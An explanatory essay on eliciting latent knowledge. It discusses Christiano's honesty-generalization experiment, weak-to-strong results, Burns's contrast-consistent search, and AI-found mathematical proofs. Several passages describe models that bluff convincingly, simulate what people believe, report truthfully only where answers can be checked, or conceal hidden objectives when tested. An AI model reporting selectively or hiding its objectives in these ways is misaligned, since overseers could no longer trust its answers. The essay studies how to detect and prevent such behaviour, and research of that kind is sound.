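In 2021, Christiano proposed studying the problem with questions that people can answer, by withholding some of the answers from training. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* describes a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict English and French text from data with few translations between them. Its developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and about definitions in a dictionary, but they can't judge its answers about tone. The model knows something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The experiment tests whether training it to answer questions about grammar and definitions is enough to make it report what it knows about tone.

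| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Not trained |

Training covers every cell but the last, which is the model's answers about tone. Bilingual speakers then grade those answers to see whether the model gets them right without that training. Questions about tone may be harder than questions about grammar, so Christiano recommends comparing two models on the same subject, only one of them trained on it. The columns could also be languages or levels of difficulty. For example, developers could check answers about texts up to an eighth-grade reading level and test the model on college texts.

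Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would fail, and added the row for plausible answers to make success more likely. A model asked whether an author is angry or sad might reply that "en colère" means "angry". Someone who knows no French can reject that reply, and can reward one that cites a particular word as a sign of sadness. They can also check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. A model that passes these checks either tells the truth about tone or bluffs convincingly. Christiano hoped that a model already trained to be accurate about grammar and definitions might learn to tell the truth about tone more easily than it would learn to bluff.

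The grid has few columns because Christiano thinks the real problem involves only a few big jumps. Training on a thousand subjects would make success on the next one more likely, since machine learning usually generalizes best from a large variety of examples. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought, and on some they make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch. Developers can train a model on all of these, but must then hope that its honesty extends to questions people never get right.

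Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. One commenter put the chance of a negative one at more than 80%, arguing that the plausibility checks would pass a completely honest model, a coherent model that is often wrong, and any model of intermediate accuracy. Christiano replied that staying coherent under all kinds of questioning takes a lot of work and basically requires understanding what the words mean to people. This reply is good for a model that makes errors at random, because its answers will eventually contradict each other, but weaker for a human simulator, whose answers are as coherent as the beliefs of the person it simulates.

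A model could fail on tone without simulating people. Christiano didn't expect models like GPT-3 to learn to tell people what they want to hear, and thought more ordinary failures of generalization would come first. A success would rule out many of those failures and leave simulation as the main reason for pessimism.

### Why French may be too easy

Christiano's biggest worry about the experiment was that pretraining text already contains something very close to honest answers to questions about French, but not to convincing bluffs. Pretraining may therefore make honesty easy to learn for a reason that doesn't apply to questions no person can answer, since nobody has written honest answers to those. A model that simulated a good French teacher would also fill in the last cell correctly.

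Christiano therefore suggested using subjects other than language. A model could learn to play the board game Go and answer questions in English, then train on some kinds of questions about Go, such as whether a group of stones is alive or dead. Better still, it could learn to play the video game StarCraft and explain what is happening, without having read anything about the game.

These two versions would test different things. People have written a lot about Go, so a model could answer as a strong human player would. The best Go programs are stronger than any person, so the informative positions would be those where the program and a professional disagree, and playing the game out would often show which was right. With a game nobody has written about, the model would have no commentator to imitate and no existing link between its concepts and words. Training one model on each kind of game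 in the same way would help show how much human text contributes to honesty and how much to simulation.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from an OpenAI team that included Burns, raises a similar worry about its own results. The team trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, to imitate people supervising a model more capable than they are. The strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors, but many of the test questions, such as simple science questions, had probably appeared in pretraining data in some form. Knowledge that no person has may never appear in that data, and may be harder to bring out.

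The researchers also acknowledge that models with so much practice at predicting people might just imitate human supervisors. The strong models in their experiments had no practice at imitating weak models, and larger ones may even have found it harder. For both reasons, the results could be too optimistic.

To test whether a model needs to have seen the answers in pretraining, the researchers used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to label pictures for stronger models that had learned from images without labels. After training on AlexNet's labels, the stronger models were considerably more accurate than AlexNet, even though they had never seen the right answers. But a model that has learned only from pictures has no model of AlexNet's judgment to reuse, so this experiment also removes the main advantage that human text might give a simulator.

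Another result from the same work bears more directly on latent knowledge. On a set of language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the base model's activations was 72% accurate. When the researchers first trained the model on the weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of probe, again fitted with correct labels, was 78% accurate. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The probe's 78% was noticeably better than the accuracy of the weakly trained model's own answers, so the model's activations contained correct information that its answers left out. But fitting the probe required correct labels, which developers wouldn't have.

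### What pretraining contributes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated this kind of training on hundreds of versions of language models from the Pythia and OLMo families, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to surpass their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on, and it was stronger in models that represented concepts more clearly as directions in their activations.

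They also analyze a simplified mathematical version, in which pretraining places the student model close enough to the correct solution for training to take it further. If d is the student's distance from the correct solution, then training on the weak supervisor's labels pulls the student toward that solution with a strength of at least

μd² − φd,

where μ reflects how strongly correct labels would pull and φ is a limit on the bias from the supervisor's errors. This is positive only when d is greater than φ/μ. Training is therefore sure to help until the student reaches that distance, after which the supervisor's bias can stop its progress. A supervisor with half the bias would let the student get twice as close.

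This supports the view that pretraining prepares a model to give better answers than the labels it is trained on. It doesn't directly favor translation over simulation when the supervisors are people, because pretraining on human text also teaches a model which mistakes people make. The simplified version has no term for a student that can already predict its supervisor.

### Tests where the raters can't tell

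Researchers can get closer to this problem by choosing a task that people do badly but for which the correct answers are recorded. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports such a test, on a task where pretrained models far outperform people. Five annotators labeled 48 examples for use in prompts and another 100 to measure human accuracy. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 54% of the first set and 60% of the second were correct.

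Neither prompting the model with these labels nor commercial post-training brought out its full ability. This is roughly what we would expect if the argument for simulation is right, though another possible explanation is that poor labels don't make the task clear. The labels were consistent despite being poor, which is another reason not to assume that coherent answers are true.

The same researchers designed a task to show the limits of a method they were testing, which uses no human labels. They made pairs of poems and defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. The method failed because it can only find a concept that the model already connects to the question, and the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. For the same reason, the method might fail to find a fact that a model uses to predict sensor readings but doesn't connect to any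 question people ask.

An experiment with the same structure as Christiano's grid had a more encouraging result. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a model first gives a right or wrong answer to a high-school question it can answer. For example, it might wrongly say that the death of cells from injury or disease is called "apoptosis" instead of "necrosis". A user then asks whether it was telling the truth, and training teaches it to admit the error. According to a summary by Dietz and colleagues, models trained this way also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives, even in tests designed to make them conceal those objectives.

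Honesty therefore generalized to a kind of question the training didn't cover. But the researchers had to know each hidden objective to tell whether the model had admitted it, and the model could have been imitating the many confessions people have written. Christiano's worry about French applies here too.

### Burns's argument from superhuman answers

Burns made a different case for optimism in 2022, as part of the reasoning behind contrast-consistent search. Burns considered a far more capable successor to GPT-3 that can predict future news articles very well. Suppose its prompt contains a series of questions that it can answer and no person can, each followed by the true answer, and ends with a new question of the same kind. Burns predicted that the model would answer the new question correctly too, because a good predictor should continue a series of correct answers with another correct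 answer.

Suppose a prompt contains correct answers to 20 yes-or-no questions on which a person could only guess. A guesser would get all 20 right with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the prompt is strong evidence that its author isn't guessing. One natural candidate for an author who would know the answers is a person writing later, after people have found them out. To continue the text as that person, the model would have to predict what people will eventually discover. This prediction should match the model's own best guess on questions that people will settle correctly, but it might not on questions they will never settle.

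Nobody can write Burns's prompt without already having the answers. Researchers could approximate it by taking a model whose training ended before people or AI systems solved a group of open problems, and prompting it with some of the solutions. But people would have been able to confirm the answers to those problems, so the model could still succeed by predicting what people would later know.

Burns then argued that a model that continues such a prompt correctly must represent whether statements are true. This would help it predict what a truthful author would write, much as representing sentiment helps it predict the rest of a review. One commenter largely agreed but thought the important question was how easily anyone could decode that representation. For Burns's plan to work, reporting the truth must be simpler than using the same knowledge to find the answer with the lowest loss. The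 commenter thought this was more likely than not, at least for models somewhat beyond human level. Burns put the probability of the underlying hypothesis at 75–80%, but most of that came from cases in which developers would have to adjust the model's prompts or training to make the hypothesis true.

Burns also recognized that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to language. MuZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level, has concepts but no words for them. A text predictor might likewise forecast an event without computing whether a given sentence about the event is true.

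Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that. If so, finding a truthlike direction in one of them is little evidence of whether a later model would separately represent what is actually true. Probe experiments since then haven't settled this, because they measure truth by what informed people already believe.

### Three bits, if anyone can get them

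Burns expected a model to keep only a few truthlike features active for most statements. It would often be useful to compute whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but seldom whether Bill Gates in particular would. If a method like contrast-consistent search could list all of these features, singling out the right one among N candidates would take

log₂ N bits.

Picking one of two candidates takes one bit of information, picking one of eight takes three, and picking one of 1,024 takes ten. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, but thought needing ten would be nearly as good.

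Farquhar and colleagues object that the list of features would be long, but its length hardly affects how many bits it takes to choose the right one. Choosing among eight billion features, one for each person in the world, would take only about 33 bits. The length matters much more for making the list, because researchers can't choose the right feature if their search never finds it.

The bits are also hard to get. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, and none if all the remaining candidates give the same answer. Three well-chosen answers could identify one feature among eight, but questions that experts answer correctly wouldn't separate the truth from expert opinion, however many were asked.

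Burns proposed a way to tell, without labels, whether a feature tracks human opinion or the model's own belief. On questions too hard for people, a feature that tracks human opinion should be near 50%, while one that tracks the model's belief should often be confident. But people can be confident about things they don't know, so a feature that tracks their opinion may be confident too. For example, many mathematicians expect the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to be true, though no one has proved it. Methods for reading a model's beliefs can also produce confidence where there is nothing to know. Canavan and colleagues found that the methods they tested were often overconfident on questions about values, which they had included as examples of impossible tasks.

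In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Gao uses the Riemann hypothesis to explain Burns's argument. If a list of correct answers to superhuman questions, including whether the hypothesis is true, would be enough to single out the direct translator, then the translator has a description no longer than that list, even though nobody knows what to write on it. The same example illustrates Gao's reply that a short description can hide an enormous computation. Whether the hypothesis is true takes one bit to state, but finding a proof took mathematicians more than a century and a half and then months of work by an AI system. A translator can't look up the result of a computation that the model hasn't carried out.

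### Answers that people didn't have

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced that proof with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026. It is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools established that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

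Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true before they understand why. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no version of the proof in ordinary language. Alpöge first gave the length as more than 250,000 pages, then said that was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000.

A model trained on human text can give people answers they don't already have. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that an expert guided Claude through months of repeated work, but also that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt and so with much less human help.

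The proof is much weaker evidence that models report what they know. A model that predicts what people would say would have answered "probably" if asked whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and it would have been right. The proof is trustworthy because computers checked it, whether or not the system that wrote it was honest.

Disproofs are better evidence, because mathematicians usually expect a conjecture to be true. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites, among recent AI results, a disproof of the unit distance conjecture and a counterexample from someone without formal mathematical training to a conjecture about certain prime numbers. A model that only predicted expert opinion would have answered these questions wrongly. However, an expert who reads a valid counterexample will accept it, so a model could find one by simulating a mathematician who works on the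 problem for a very long time. The result alone doesn't show which process the model used.

Chandra and colleagues tested models on 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that would be very hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The corrected solutions matched Astra's answers each time.

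A simulator of the expert who wrote the solution would have repeated the expert's error. But the experts recognized these slips when they looked again, so a simulator of a more careful physicist would also have given the right answer. Using the uncorrected solutions as training labels would have penalized Astra's correct answers.

The problems were also close to what people had written. Most required adapting a known technique, and Astra still solved 46 without web access, which suggests it had memorized much of the relevant literature. It rejected two others as impossible in that test, but solved both when it could search the web.

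### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". With such a test, training can reward a model for being right even when people are wrong, which favors using the model's picture of the world over its picture of human opinion. This applies only to questions that have a test, so a model could learn to report what it knows on those and predict what people would say on the rest.

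Suppose, using invented numbers, that this mixed reporter takes 100 more bits to describe than one that translates everywhere, because it has to recognize which kind of question it has received. Suppose also, as in the earlier examples, that each label a reporter fails to match adds 10 bits to its loss. If raters share a misconception on 11 of the questions that have no test, the translator fails to match those 11 labels, which adds 110 bits to its loss. The mixed reporter's total is then 10 bits lower. Recognizing the kind of question might take even fewer than 100 extra bits, since a model already has to distinguish a mathematical proof from advice about diet.

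If developers left those questions out of training, the translator would keep its 100-bit lead. When people can't judge answers well, leaving questions unlabeled may therefore be better than using human labels. Christiano's plausibility checks are a compromise, because they teach a model what kind of answer people want without rewarding any particular answer. But these checks can also favor the mixed reporter if people find the truth implausible.

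Another response is to help people check the answers to more questions. The commenter who doubted that honesty would generalize was more hopeful about this, and thought that there might be very few questions people couldn't answer if AI systems helped them break problems down and weigh the arguments on each side. Christiano usually thinks along these lines too, but expects the approach to be inadequate in some cases. Gao has pointed out that if people could scale up science easily enough to answer any question themselves, eliciting a model's knowledge would save effort but wouldn't make anything fundamentally new possible.

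The Riemann proof strongly supports this approach in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of an argument that no person can read. Most subjects have no program that can do this. Lean can't certify, for example, that a plan leaves the diamond in the SmartVault. Chandra and colleagues observe that even in theoretical physics, a calculation with a verifiable answer comes late, after someone has chosen a theory and decided which questions to ask about it. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, current agents are worse at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem is too hard. Errors in these judgments are also harder to notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that when a real task has no correct labels, a method for eliciting knowledge can fail without anyone noticing.

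No formal check can determine whether Claude has correctly identified the proof's main ideas. Claude might describe the steps the proof most depends on, or it might leave them out and give an explanation that number theorists would find natural, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1. Mathematicians could compare the explanation with the code as they come to understand the proof. This would make the proof a useful test of translation, because the correct explanation already exists in the code and no person knew it when the model finished training.

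### Knowledge that doesn't come from text

Both opposing views of human text assume that the model learned from that text whatever people want to ask it about. But models increasingly also learn from images, machine data, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. If a model discovers something this way that no person has noticed, its training text won't contain people's opinions about the discovery or words for it.

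Both views then lose some support, but the case for a translator loses more. A human simulator can still answer by working out what a person would conclude from the same evidence, even if that answer is "I don't know" or a familiar explanation that happens to be wrong. A translator needs a new way to put the discovery into words. This is closer to the original SmartVault, where translation could be harder than simulation even though the predictor had never learned from text.

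People would also find the answers harder to judge. The commenter who doubted Christiano's experiment was pessimistic about people who know no French supervising answers about French, and substantially more pessimistic about people supervising answers about the meaning of the activations that neural networks pass to one another. People at least have some idea of how human languages work, which helps them recognize an implausible translation.

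But reinforcement learning also weakens a model's tendency to predict people on the tasks it covers, because it rewards getting results rather than writing what an author would have written. If the model writes out its reasoning during this training, it may also have to put new discoveries into some kind of words to use them later. Intermediate results written in Lean have an exact meaning even if no mathematician has a name for them, but words in ordinary language may not carry their usual meaning, which was one of Gao's worries about written reasoning.

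The experiment with AlexNet is modest evidence that a model can connect human labels to concepts it learned without text, and can apply those labels more accurately than the labeler. The labels all named kinds of objects that people already recognize. It would be harder to teach a model that plays StarCraft to explain a strategy that no person has used, because the people training the model would have no label for it.
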